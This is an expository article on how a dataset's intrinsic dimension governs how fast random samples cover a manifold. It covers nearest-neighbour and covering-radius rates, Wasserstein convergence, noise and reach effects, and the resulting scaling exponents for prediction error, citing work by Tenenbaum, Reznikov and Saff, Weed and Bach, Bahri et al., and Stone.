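# How the intrinsic dimension of data sets the rate at which samples cover a distribution

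## Intrinsic dimension, ambient dimension and coverage

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset, d, is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. The ambient dimension, D, is the number of coordinates of each data point. For photographs, and probably for many other kinds of data, d is far smaller than D. This matters in statistics and machine learning because a model learns from a finite sample of n points, and as n grows, the gaps between samples close at a rate that depends on d.

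A curve in three-dimensional space is the simplest case. Locating a point on it takes three numbers, so D = 3, but anyone who knows the curve's shape needs only the distance along it from one end, so d = 1. Cayton (2005), in *Algorithms for manifold learning*, notes that such a curve has no volume and no area, although the space around it has both. Similarly, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so it is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. In a series of such images showing one head turning under one lamp, thousands of brightness values change together as functions of a single angle, so the images trace out a curve. If the head also nods, they trace out a surface.

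In the late 1990s, Tenenbaum tried almost exactly this in *Mapping a manifold of perceptual observations*, using 10,000 computer-rendered greyscale images of a head (D = 1,024). Without any information about the poses, the Isomap algorithm found two dimensions in the data, which correlated with the two viewing angles at 0.99 and 0.95.

Such a curve or surface is called a manifold, which is a set that looks like a piece of flat d-dimensional space near each of its points. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. So is a rolled-up sheet of paper, where two points on neighbouring layers can be close in a straight line but far apart along the paper.

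### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis is that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a set of much lower dimension. Parts of the idea predate the name, and Robert Bennett wrote about the "intrinsic dimensionality" of collections of signals in 1965. In December 2000, *Science* published two algorithms for recovering manifolds from data, one by Roweis and Saul and the other a revised Isomap by Tenenbaum et al. (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. In a commentary in the same issue, *The Manifold Ways of Perception*, Seung and Lee (2000) connected the algorithms to the old question of how people see an object as unchanging when its image constantly changes. In deep learning, the hypothesis was the premise of one of the perspectives in the review *Representation Learning* (2012). Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing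 the Manifold Hypothesis*, gave an algorithm that can test the hypothesis on a sample. They attribute the low dimension to physical constraints on whatever produced the data, and give the example of 3 by 3 pixel patches, which are points in nine dimensions but lie approximately on a two-dimensional surface called the Klein bottle.

*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives two informal reasons to believe that images in general have low intrinsic dimension. First, images are very sparse among pixel arrays, since filling in pixels at random would practically never produce one. Second, the set of images is in some sense smooth, since an image stays an image under a slight deformation, such as a small change of pose or lighting.

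The first reason, rarity, cannot establish low dimension on its own. Shortening every side of the cube of all possible 32 by 32 colour images by one per cent leaves a cube that still has all 3,072 dimensions but only about four parts in 10^14 of the original volume. The second reason shows that pictures can vary in some directions, but it sets no upper limit on how many. The dimension therefore has to be measured, and it may vary even within data that suit the hypothesis. When Tenenbaum et al. ran Isomap on handwritten 2s, they did not expect one dimension to hold throughout, and they found tendrils sticking out of the main mass where writers had added a flourish. Weaker versions of the hypothesis allow for this by letting the data lie only near a manifold, or on several manifolds of different dimension.

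### Covering number and reach

The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius ε needed to cover it. With balls of radius one centimetre, a curve one metre long takes about 50, a sheet one metre square takes nearly 4,000, and a solid cubic metre takes hundreds of thousands. Halving the radius multiplies these counts by about 2, 4 and 8. For a d-dimensional sphere, the count is a constant times ε^(-d) (Reznikov and Saff, 2015, *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*), and the same power holds for smooth manifolds generally. The ambient dimension D does not appear in this formula because a small ball centred on a curve covers a length of about 2ε, whether the curve sits in three dimensions or in 3,072.

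This works only while the balls are small compared with the bends in the manifold. The relevant scale is the reach, which is the largest distance r such that every point less than r from the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius R has reach R, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Two parallel sheets one centimetre apart have a reach of at most half a centimetre. Sharp bends and near-contacts both make the reach small, and a ball wider than the reach can contain pieces of the manifold that are far apart when measured along it. Data can also show one dimension at coarse resolution and another at fine resolution, just as a garden hose looks like a curve from a distance and a surface close up.

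Reach also affects how much data a guarantee requires. In the test of Fefferman and colleagues, the number of samples required grows with V/τ^d, where V is the manifold's volume and τ is its reach, and does not depend on the ambient dimension D. Up to a constant, V/τ^d is the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover the manifold. Narayanan and Mitter had already found, in *Sample Complexity of Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, that a nearly optimal manifold can be fitted with a number of samples that does not depend on D.

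### How to read a scaling exponent

It follows from the covering count that n samples leave gaps of order n^(-1/d) at best. This is a power law, a relation of the form error ∝ n^(-α), where α is the scaling exponent. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line of slope -α. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is four times as much when α is 1/2, about a thousand times when α is 0.1, and about a million times when α is 0.05. With α = 1/d, the factor is 2^d.

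| Data | D | d | Data needed to halve the gaps, if D set the rate | The same, since d sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve in space | 3 | 1 | 8 times | 2 times |
| Head at two viewing angles (Tenenbaum) | 1,024 | 2 | about 10^308 times | 4 times |
| Face with two pose angles and a moving light (Tenenbaum et al.) | 4,096 | 3 | about 10^1233 times | 8 times |

The exponent does not determine the constant in front of the power law, so a curve with a worse exponent can still be lower at every practical sample size. Many measured errors also level off above zero, for instance because some labels are wrong. The power law then describes only the error above that floor.

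The fourth column shows what Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. The volume of a space grows so fast with its dimension that any feasible sample becomes sparse. A hundred evenly spaced points put every part of a unit interval within 0.01 of a sample. The same spacing in a ten-dimensional cube takes 10^20 points. Methods that estimate a probability density directly from samples also need an amount of data exponential in D. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report that on a manifold the amount is exponential in d instead, which is far less. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) cites estimates of no more than 43 for the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with over 150,000 coordinates each, but argues that this is still too large for the sample sizes in use. At d = 43, halving the gaps between samples would take about nine trillion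 times the data. If models do well on such images, low intrinsic dimension can be only part of the explanation.

### What models learn from samples

A predictive model learns to approximate a target function. During training it receives pairs, such as an image and the name of the object in it, and an optimizer adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, a numerical penalty for wrong answers. The samples give the target function's value at n points. Everywhere else the model has to estimate it, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how far away the nearest samples are and how abruptly the function changes between them. The smoothness s of the target function is roughly the number of derivatives it has. The smoothness m of a manifold is the same idea applied to its shape.

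A diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind many image generators, learns to produce new data resembling its training set by learning to remove noise. During training, random noise of known strength σ is added to an image, and the network estimates the clean original. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, each weighted by its probability given the noisy image. Subtracting the noisy image from this average and dividing by σ² gives the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noised data. The score points in the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable fastest. When the data lie on a manifold and the noise is slight, this direction points back towards the manifold. Boyd-Graber's lecture slides *Autoencoders* describe a similar idea for an older relative of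 the diffusion model, which learns the manifold by perturbing the input and trying to correct the noise. To make a new image, the diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

The network is trained on only n images from the distribution. The denoiser with the lowest possible training loss averages over those n images alone, and using it to remove all the noise reproduces one of them. This is memorization, the reproduction of training examples in place of new samples from the distribution. A network that fits its training set less exactly can instead generate samples that lie close to the manifold but far from every training image. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes such samples and formally calls this property "coverage".

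### Four measures of coverage

The "coverage" of a sample can refer to any of four quantities. "Coverage error" is a general name for how far the sample is from representing the whole distribution.

The covering radius is the largest distance from any point of the manifold to its nearest sample. The average distance to the nearest sample is the mean distance from a new random point of the distribution to the closest of the n samples. The Wasserstein distance, W1, compares proportions as well as positions. If the distribution is a layer of sand and the sample is n equal heaps, W1 is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn the layer into the heaps. Test loss is a trained model's average penalty on examples outside its training data, so it depends on the model and the task as well as on the sample.

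The covering radius and the average distance to the nearest sample can fall at quite different rates. Reznikov and Saff give an extreme case, the interval from 0 to 1 together with an isolated point at 2 that random sampling has zero probability of hitting. The average distance goes to zero as samples accumulate, but the covering radius never falls below 1. On a well-behaved manifold the difference is slight. The covering radius of n random points is of order (log n / n)^(1/d), and *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius* (Breger, Ehler and Gräf, 2016) shows that placing the points carefully removes only the logarithmic factor.

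W1 can differ sharply from both. Suppose half the data lie on one short line segment and half on another, with a gap of 1 between them and a total length of 1. After 10,000 random draws, the average distance to the nearest sample is about 0.00005. But the share of draws on each segment typically differs from one half by about 0.4 percentage points. That much probability mass has to cross the gap, so W1 is typically at least about 0.004, eighty times larger. The imbalance shrinks only as n^(-1/2), whereas the nearest-sample distance shrinks as 1/n.

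In high dimension, a random sample can give good averages even when it leaves large holes. Breger and colleagues also consider how well the average of a sufficiently smooth function over n random points matches its true average over the manifold. The error falls as n^(-1/2) whatever the manifold's dimension d, while for d = 20 the holes shrink only as n^(-1/20).

The exponent also depends on assumptions about noise and smoothness. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) compares several published rates for reconstructing a manifold from samples. The error is the largest distance from any point on either the true or the fitted manifold to the other manifold. With noise perpendicular to the manifold, the exponent is 2/(2+d). This is a minimax rate, the best that any estimator can guarantee for the hardest case in a stated class. With little or no noise, fitting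 flat patches gives 1/d, and exploiting the manifold's smoothness gives m/d, where m measures that smoothness. One of the paper's test sets consists of small images of shapes that vary in size, orientation and position, so d = 4. Ignoring logarithms, halving the error on this set would take 8 times the data at the first rate, 16 times at the second, and about 2.5 times at the third if m = 3.

Test loss depends least on geometry. If an image's label depends only on which of two well-separated clusters it belongs to, a few labelled samples can bring the error to zero while still covering both clusters poorly. No amount of coverage helps predict labels that are assigned at random.

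## How fast random samples fill a manifold

### The mass of a small ball

The probability that one random draw lands within a distance r of a given point is called the mass of the ball of radius r around that point. Suppose the data are uniformly distributed over a closed d-dimensional manifold of volume V (a length if d = 1, an area if d = 2). If r is small compared with the reach, the piece of manifold inside the ball is nearly a flat d-dimensional disc. Its volume is about c_d r^d, where c_d is the volume of the d-dimensional unit ball (2 for d = 1, π for d = 2 and about 2.55 for d = 10). The mass of the ball is therefore about c_d r^d / V. The ball has D dimensions, but its mass scales with d rather than D because all the data lie on the manifold.

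*Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples* (Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger, 2004) bounds the error that curvature can cause in this approximation. On a manifold of reach τ, the ball of radius r contains at least (1 - r²/4τ²)^(d/2) times the flat volume. For d = 10, this lower bound is 99% of the flat volume when r is a tenth of the reach, and 72% when r is half the reach.

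### The average distance to the nearest sample

The nearest of n samples is farther than r from a given point exactly when all n draws miss the ball of radius r. The probability of this is (1 - c_d r^d / V)^n, which is close to exp(-n c_d r^d / V). Integrating that probability over r gives the mean distance:

mean nearest-sample distance ≈ Γ(1 + 1/d) · (V / (n c_d))^(1/d)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Γ(1 + 1/d) always lies between 0.88 and 1, so it barely changes the result. *Scaling universalities of kth-nearest neighbor distances on closed manifolds* (Percus and Martin, 1998) derives the formula for a manifold of volume 1. *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution* (Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti, 2003) gives a shortcut for flat space. If the space is divided into n equal cells, each contains about one sample. Each cell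 has volume V/n and width (V/n)^(1/d), which is roughly the distance between neighbours. The shortcut gives the right exponent and a roughly correct constant. Its estimate is twice the true mean at d = 1 and about 30% too low at d = 30.

In a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 with opposite faces joined, so that it has no boundary, the average distance from a point to the nearest of a million random samples is 0.22. In 30 dimensions, the formula applies only with at least about 28 trillion samples. With fewer, the average distance exceeds 1/2, and balls of that radius wrap around the cube and overlap themselves.

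Curvature has little effect once the samples are dense. Percus and Martin show that on a closed surface the first correction to the average distance depends only on the surface's topology. With a thousand samples, the average distances on a sphere and a doughnut of equal area differ by about one part in 4,000. In higher dimensions the correction shrinks more slowly as n grows, roughly as n^(-2/d).

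Their formula also covers the second-nearest sample, the third-nearest and so on, and all of these distances shrink as n^(-1/d). In high dimensions, the distances are also nearly equal. On a line, the tenth-nearest sample is on average ten times as far away as the nearest. At d = 10 it is only 32% farther away, and at d = 30 only 10%.

### What more data buys

Because the distance is proportional to n^(-1/d), halving it takes 2^d times as many samples.

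| d | Data needed to halve the distance | Fall in distance from 10 times the data | Fall in distance from 1,000 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 90% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 4 times | 68% | 97% |
| 5 | 32 times | 37% | 75% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 21% | 50% |
| 30 | about a billion times | 7% | 21% |
| 3,072 | about 10^925 times | 0.075% | 0.2% |

The last row applies to a distribution that fills the whole space of 32 by 32 colour images, where no realistic amount of data would noticeably reduce the distance. At d = 10, collecting a thousand times as much data is expensive but conceivable. At d = 30, the same increase reduces the distance by only a fifth, so samples can remain far apart even if the manifold hypothesis is correct.

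### The largest hole

Even when the average distance to the nearest sample is small, the samples can leave a few large holes. Bounding the covering radius requires showing that every point of the manifold has a sample nearby, and there are infinitely many points. A net reduces the check to a finite number of them. It is a set of points on the manifold that are all at least r apart, to which no more can be added. Every point of the manifold is then within r of a net point, since otherwise it could be added to the net. If the ball of radius r around each net point contains a sample, every point of the manifold is within 2r of a sample.

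The balls of radius r/2 around the chosen points do not overlap, so there are at most about 2^d V / (c_d r^d) of them. If p is the mass of a ball of radius r, this bound equals 2^d / p. A given ball of radius r is empty with probability at most e^(-np). The probability that at least one of these balls is empty is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), which is at most (2^d / p) e^(-np). Choosing r so that p = 2 log n / n makes this 2^d / (2n log n), which goes to zero as n grows. Solving for r gives (2V log n / (n c_d))^(1/d). With high probability, the covering radius is at most twice that, so its order is (log n / n)^(1/d).

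Reznikov and Saff prove their general bound in this way, then use a finer net to find the exact constant. On a smooth closed manifold with uniform data, the ratio of the expected covering radius to (V log n / (n c_d))^(1/d) tends to 1. The logarithm arises because every ball has to receive a sample. Similarly, someone who buys random cards to complete a set makes most of the purchases while trying to get the last few.

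By these formulas, the largest hole among a million samples has a radius 14 times the average distance from a point to its nearest sample at d = 1, but only 1.4 times at d = 10 and 1.1 times at d = 30. In high dimension, then, coverage is poor almost everywhere, since nearly every point is about as far from its nearest sample as the center of the largest hole is.

Edges increase the constant, because part of a ball centred near an edge lies outside the data. Reznikov and Saff's limits imply that at d = 10, the covering radius is about 6% larger for a solid ball than for a closed manifold of equal volume, and about 48% larger for a cube. Edges don't change the exponent, which holds even for sets that aren't manifolds, as long as the mass of a small ball of radius r is of order r^d everywhere. Reznikov and Saff apply the result to the Cantor set, which is formed by removing the middle third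 of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. Its dimension is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63, so halving the covering radius takes about 1.55 times as much data, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

### Why no choice of points does better

The covering radius ρ has a lower bound even if the n points are placed with perfect knowledge of the manifold. Balls of radius ρ around the points cover the manifold, so their total volume, n c_d ρ^d, is at least V. Therefore ρ is at least (V / (n c_d))^(1/d), apart from small corrections for curvature. Reznikov and Saff prove a lower bound of this form, with a less exact constant, for general compact sets.

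A similar counting argument gives a lower bound on the average distance. Assigning every point of the manifold to the nearest of the n chosen points divides the manifold into n cells. Of all cells with a given volume, a ball has the smallest mean distance to its centre, which is d/(d+1) times its radius. The average distance is therefore at least d/(d+1) · (V / (n c_d))^(1/d). At d = 10, this bound is only 4% below the average for random samples, and about 1.6 times as many random samples would reach it. The gap is larger for the covering radius, where matching the lower bound for a million points takes about 17 million random ones, whatever the dimension. Careful selection can thus save a good deal of data, but only by a constant or logarithmic factor, so the exponent remains 1/d.

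The volume count limits how finely n points can cover a manifold, but it does not limit a model that uses those points to infer where the manifold lies and then generates more points on it. According to *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, this is how diffusion models can cover a smooth manifold more finely than their training data.

### The Wasserstein distance

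W1 between the sample and the distribution is at least the average nearest-sample distance, because all of the distribution's mass has to move at least as far as the nearest sample point. The volume count therefore also shows that W1 is at least of order n^(-1/d). Wrong proportions in the sample can also increase W1, but Richard Dudley showed in 1969 that for d > 2 its expected value is still of order n^(-1/d). *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) extended the result to other Wasserstein distances and to a wide class of distributions, including those with a density on a compact d-dimensional manifold.

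The proof moves the mass in stages. Each stage divides the manifold into about ε^(-d) cells of width ε. A cell of mass p is expected to contain np samples, but the actual count is typically off by about √(np), so the cell's share of the sample is off by about √(p/n). Over all the cells, the misplaced mass adds up to about √(ε^(-d)/n). This mass has to move a distance of about ε to reach the right cells, so the mass times the distance at this scale is about ε^(1-d/2) / √n. The proof starts with large cells, repeats the correction with cells a third as wide each time, and stops at width n^(-1/d), where each cell contains about one sample.

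For d > 2, the smallest cells contribute the most error, of order n^(-1/d). At d = 1, the largest cells contribute the most, so the error is of order n^(-1/2), as it was for the two separate line segments. At d = 2, every scale contributes about n^(-1/2) and the number of scales grows with log n, so this argument gives (log n)/√n. Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády proved in 1984 that the exact order for uniform data on a square is √(log n / n). *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) gives bounds for finite n in every dimension and extends them to some dependent samples, such as the successive states of a Markov chain.

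Random samples are again nearly as good as any other choice of points. Weed and Bach's lower bound holds for every distribution concentrated on n points, so neither moving the points nor giving them unequal weights improves the exponent. Boissard and Le Gouic (2011), in *On the mean speed of convergence of empirical and occupation measures*, had also found that random samples match, or come close to, the best possible n-point approximation in several cases. A large random sample is also unlikely to do much worse than average. If the data have diameter 1, Weed and Bach show that W1 exceeds its expected value by more than t with probability at most exp(-2nt²). With a million samples, the chance that it exceeds its expected value by more than 0.002 is at most about 1 in 3,000, in any dimension.

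For a function fixed before the samples are drawn, the sample average has an error of order n^(-1/2) in any dimension. W1 can shrink more slowly because it is the largest error over all functions whose slope is at most 1, and the worst function depends on where the samples fall. One candidate for the worst function is the distance to the nearest sample. Its average over the samples is zero, so its error equals its average over the manifold, which is the mean nearest-sample distance.

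### Volume and reach

The average distance is proportional to V^(1/d), where V is the manifold's volume, so volume has little direct effect on it in high dimension. At d = 10, a manifold with a thousand times the volume has gaps only about twice as wide for the same number of samples. Keeping the gaps the same width would take a thousand times as many samples, because the number needed is proportional to V.

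Reach determines how many samples are needed before the n^(-1/d) law holds. A thread that runs back and forth through a cube one metre wide, with neighbouring strands one centimetre apart, is about 10 kilometres long and has dimension 1. With fewer than about a million samples, the gaps along the thread are wider than one centimetre, so the nearest sample is often on a neighbouring strand. The samples then behave like samples from a solid cube, and the distance to the nearest sample falls as n^(-1/3). It falls as 1/n only once there are more samples than this.

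Niyogi and colleagues calculated how many samples are enough to recover a manifold's homology, which records how many separate pieces the manifold has and what kinds of holes it has. Their method puts a ball of radius ε around every sample and takes the union of the balls. If ε is less than half the reach and every point of the manifold has a sample within ε/2, the union has the same homology as the manifold. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of samples that guarantees this is the manifold's volume divided by the volume of a ball of radius ε/4. For an ordinary sphere, with ε just under half the reach, about 3,000 random points are enough for 99% confidence. For a ten-dimensional sphere, the same formula gives about 300 billion. Fewer points may be enough, but the growth with dimension comes from the ratio of volumes and is hard to avoid. The paper also covers noisy samples close to the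 manifold, and *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) shows how to clean up samples that include points farther away.

For real data, nobody knows V or τ in advance. Koulakis and Seibold point out that many guarantees depend on such constants, which can only be estimated from the data they are meant to describe. Estimating the reach can be even harder than covering the manifold. Where curvature limits the reach, they cite a guaranteed rate of n^(-2/(3d-1)) for the error in 1/τ, even when the manifold's directions at each sample are known. At that rate, halving the error when d = 4 takes about 45 times as much data, while halving the gaps takes 16 times as much.

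### Rare regions

A limit theorem for nearest-neighbour distances in *Multivariate goodness-of-fit on flat and curved spaces via nearest neighbor distances* (2016) implies that replacing the uniform density with an uneven density f changes only the constant. The factor V^(1/d) becomes the integral of f^(1-1/d) over the manifold. This integral is never larger than V^(1/d), so for a manifold of given volume, uniform data have the largest average distance. The average is smaller for uneven data because most new points fall where most of the samples are.

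Samples cover the sparse parts of a distribution less closely, because a region of probability mass p receives only about np of the n samples. Suppose one half of a ten-dimensional manifold holds 99% of the data and the other half holds 1%. Compared with uniform data, the average distance to the nearest sample is about 6% smaller over the whole distribution but 48% larger within the sparse half.

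A small enough region may receive no samples. The probability that n samples all miss a region of mass p is about e^(-np), so it takes about 1/p samples to expect one hit, and about 3/p to have a 95% chance of one. Hitting all of k such regions takes more. By the union bound, as Niyogi and colleagues state it, (1/p)(log k + log(1/δ)) samples are enough to do so with probability at least 1 - δ. For given p and k, these sample counts do not depend on the intrinsic dimension. If a thousand kinds of rare image each make up one image in a million, a dataset of a million images is likely to lack about 370 of them, and it would need about 11.5 million images to include them all with 99% confidence.

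Such omissions hardly affect W1 or the average distance. Leaving out a region with a millionth of the probability adds at most about a millionth of the data's diameter to either. But it can make the covering radius as large as the distance from that region to the rest of the data. If the isolated point in Reznikov and Saff's example has probability p instead of zero, the usual log n / n rate returns only after about 1/p samples.

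The density can also change the exponent if it goes to zero or infinity at some point. If it vanishes in proportion to the a-th power of the distance from that point, a small ball of radius r centered there has mass of order r^(d+a), and the gaps there shrink as if the dimension were d + a. Reznikov and Saff work out an example in which the density instead becomes infinite, at both ends of an interval. Very close to the ends, the gaps are of order 1/n², much smaller than the gaps of order log n / n in the middle.

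### Noise and the scale of the gaps

Real measurements lie near a manifold at best. If noise moves the points in all D directions, the distribution is strictly D-dimensional, and its W1 must eventually fall as slowly as n^(-1/D). Weed and Bach show that this slow phase can start very late. If the points typically lie within σ of a d-dimensional set, W1 falls as n^(-1/d) until n is of order σ^(-d), when the gaps between samples have shrunk to about σ. For data of diameter 1 and σ = 0.01, σ^(-d) is a million at d = 3 and 10^10 at d = 5, but with its constants and logarithm included, their proof guarantees the fast rate at d = 5 only up to about 160,000 samples.

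In this result, σ is the total distance from the manifold. Independent noise of standard deviation s in each coordinate moves a point by about s√D, or 55s for a 32 by 32 colour image. Noise that is faint in every pixel can therefore be large compared with the gaps between clean samples. Once the noise is much larger than these gaps, more data barely brings neighbouring samples closer, because two noisy copies of the same clean image are about √2 σ apart, and finding a pair at half that distance would take a number of copies exponential in D.

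Data in ten tight clusters, each a ball of radius 0.01, also look like ten points at first. Weed and Bach guarantee an error of order n^(-1/2) for up to 25,000 samples, whatever D is. After that, the dimension inside the clusters begins to matter. Similarly, a garden hose 30 metres long and 6 centimetres around looks like a curve until it has about 500 samples on it, and then like a surface. The wound thread changes in the other direction, looking three-dimensional at first and one-dimensional once there are enough samples.

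The rate of coverage therefore depends on the dimension of the data at the current width of the gaps. Weed and Bach prove that this dimension can grow in almost any pattern as the gaps shrink. For any error curve whose exponent starts below 1/2, never increases with n, and eventually settles at a positive value, they construct a distribution whose W1 follows that curve up to a constant. So even if the error follows a straight line on logarithmic axes over one range of n, the slope may differ at ten times the data.

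Block, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distance*, found this problem in images of handwritten sevens. They drew pairs of samples of 32 to 2,048 images and computed W1 between the two samples in each pair. With ordinary straight-line distances, the results did not yet follow a power law. When they approximated distances along the manifold by adding up short steps between neighbouring images, the results came much closer to one. They infer that this manifold, like the wound thread, has parts that are far apart along it but close together in pixel space, and that this small reach delays the n^(-1/d) law.

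## How coverage limits prediction error

### From nearest-sample distance to test loss

A model that is correct at every training point can still be wrong between them, but its error is small close to a training point if both its output and the target function change gradually. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses this to bound the test loss.

The error bound assumes that the data come from a d-dimensional manifold and that the model matches the target function at all n training points. It also assumes that the model, the target and the loss are Lipschitz, which means that their steepness is at most K_f, K_F and K_L respectively.

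Let x be a test point and r its distance from the nearest training point. Over that distance, the model's output changes by at most K_f r and the target by at most K_F r. The two agree at the training point, so at x they differ by at most (K_f + K_F) r, and the loss is at most K_L times this difference. Averaging over test points turns r into the mean nearest-sample distance, which is of order n^(-1/d):

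average test loss ≤ K_L (K_f + K_F) · (mean nearest-sample distance) = O(n^(-1/d))

In the earlier example of a million samples in a ten-dimensional cube, the mean distance is 0.22. If the loss is the absolute error and both slopes are at most 1, the average error is at most 0.44. The n^(-1/d) rate requires K_f to stay bounded as n grows, because a model that gets steeper as it fits more points could cancel the gain from their closer spacing.

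### Faster powers for smooth functions

For smooth functions the loss usually falls faster than this bound. Bahri and colleagues expand the loss at a test point as a power series in the displacement from the nearest training point. The loss is zero at the training point, which is also its minimum, so the series has no constant or linear term. If the first remaining term has power q, the loss is proportional to n^(-q/d), where q is at least 2.

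For squared error, the exponent depends on how well the model follows the target between samples. If a model copies the nearest label, its error grows in proportion to r, so its squared error grows as r² and the exponent is 2/d. A piecewise linear model can match the target's slope as well as its value. Its remaining error comes from the target's curvature and grows as r², so its squared error grows as r⁴ and the exponent is 4/d. ReLU networks are piecewise linear because each unit outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. The 4/d exponent is an estimate of typical behaviour, not a theorem, but it closely matched the exponents in Bahri and colleagues' teacher-student tests, in which one network learns to imitate another.

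At d = 20, halving the loss takes about a million times as much data if the exponent is 1/d, 1,024 times if it is 2/d, and 32 times if it is 4/d.

Zhao and Ren (2026) give the general form in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. They divide the d-dimensional manifold into K cells of width about K^(-1/d) and approximate the target in each cell by a Taylor polynomial. If the target has smoothness s, the error is at most of order K^(-s/d), and the squared error is at most of order K^(-2s/d). With a fixed number of noise-free samples per cell, K is proportional to the total number of samples n, so the squared error is at most of order n^(-2s/d). The exponent 2s/d is 2/d for s = 1 and 4/d for s = 2.

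Classifiers usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Zhao and Ren show that the excess cross-entropy is at most a constant times the squared error in the probabilities, as long as no predicted probability falls below some fixed positive value.

### Averaging out noise

Suppose each label equals the target's value plus a random error of standard deviation σ. Neighbouring samples are about n^(-1/d) apart, but their labels still differ by about σ, so a model that fits both labels has a slope of about σ n^(1/d) between them. Bahri and colleagues' bound multiplies this slope by a distance of order n^(-1/d), so the bound stays near σ however large n becomes.

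Averaging several labels reduces the noise, but it brings in samples from farther away. Leaving out constants, a ball of radius h around x contains about n h^d samples, and averaging over them leaves a variance of σ²/(n h^d). The target's value at those samples also differs from its value at x, and the resulting systematic error is the bias. Fitting a polynomial of degree s - 1 to the samples, instead of taking a plain average, reduces the bias to order h^s. Altogether,

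squared error ≈ h^(2s) + σ²/(n h^d)

A larger radius h increases the bias and reduces the variance. The best radius makes the two terms about equal, which requires h to be of order n^(-1/(2s+d)). The squared error is then of order n^(-2s/(2s+d)).

For a million samples with d = 4, s = 2 and σ = 1, the best radius is about 0.18. A ball of that radius contains about 1,000 samples, and bias and variance each contribute about 0.001 to the squared error. The nearest sample is about 0.03 away, but a prediction from its label alone would have a variance of 1.

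Stone's *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982) proved that this is the minimax rate. A target made of small bumps shows why no method can beat it. Each bump has width h and height about h^s, the most that a limit on the derivatives allows, and points up or down at random. About n h^d noisy samples fall on each bump, and they reveal its direction reliably only if h^(2s) is well above σ²/(n h^d). At the width where these two quantities are equal, every method gets a sizeable fraction of the bumps wrong, so its squared error is of order h^(2s).

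Stone's theorem also gives a rate for the largest error in a region. This rate has n/log n in place of n, just as the covering radius exceeds the average nearest-sample distance by a factor that is a power of log n.

### Smoothness against dimension

The exponent 2s/(2s+d) depends only on the ratio of d to s. A target with ten derivatives in 20 dimensions has the same exponent as one with one derivative in two dimensions. The table gives exponents for squared error at d = 20, and its last column gives the exponents that would apply if the ambient dimension of a 32 by 32 colour image set the rate.

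| s | Exponent without noise | Exponent with noise | Data needed to halve the squared error, with noise | The same, if D = 3,072 set the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2,048 times | about 10^463 times |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 64 times | about 10^231 times |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4 times | about 10^47 times |

Smoothness can thus make up for a dimension of 20, but ten derivatives are nowhere near enough for a dimension of 3,072.

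Even at d = 20, the exponent of 0.5 applies only to very large samples. Using ten derivatives means fitting polynomials of degree 9 in 20 variables, each with about ten million coefficients. Noise in the estimated coefficients adds a squared error of about σ²/n per coefficient, so a million samples are far too few. A linear fit, which uses two derivatives, has only 21 coefficients. *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* (2021) shows that the classical rate can underestimate the error when n is too small, and that the best number of derivatives to use depends on n and d.

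Noise matters less in high dimension than the formula suggests. Averaging helps only when σ is larger than the error that would remain without noise, which is about n^(-s/d). Ignoring constants, noise begins to slow learning at about σ^(-d/s) samples. If σ is 1% of the target's range and s = 2, that is 10,000 samples at d = 4 but 10^20 at d = 20. With noise this mild, a 20-dimensional problem would follow the noise-free exponent 2s/d at any realistic sample size. Standard minimax results do not track σ closely enough to recover the noise-free rate when σ is set to zero. *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation* (DeVore, 2025) derives a minimax rate that varies continuously with σ and reaches the noise-free rate at σ = 0.

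### Methods that adapt to an unknown manifold

In Stone's theorem, d is the number of coordinates. Someone who knew that a set of images lay on a particular 20-dimensional manifold could describe each image by 20 numbers and obtain the rate for d = 20. Several standard methods reach the same rate even when the manifold is unknown. They use nearby samples, and the number of these depends on the manifold's dimension d, not on the ambient dimension D.

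Local polynomial regression fits a polynomial around each x, giving more weight to closer samples. Bickel and Li (2007), in *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds*, apply it to all D coordinates, as if the data filled the whole space. The bias is of order h^s, because the Taylor expansion works in the original coordinates. The variance is of order 1/(n h^d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. The argument requires little of the manifold beyond straight-line distances between nearby points being roughly proportional to distances along it. Bickel and Li call their calculations "semi heuristic" and give no careful minimax proof.

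The best radius is of order n^(-1/(2s+d)), so it depends on d. Bickel and Li therefore estimate d from the data, then choose the constant that multiplies this rate by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on samples left out of the fit. In their simulation of 200 noisy observations along a curve in three-dimensional space, the estimated dimension was 1.02, and regression on all three coordinates did almost as well as regression on the single coordinate from which all three were generated.

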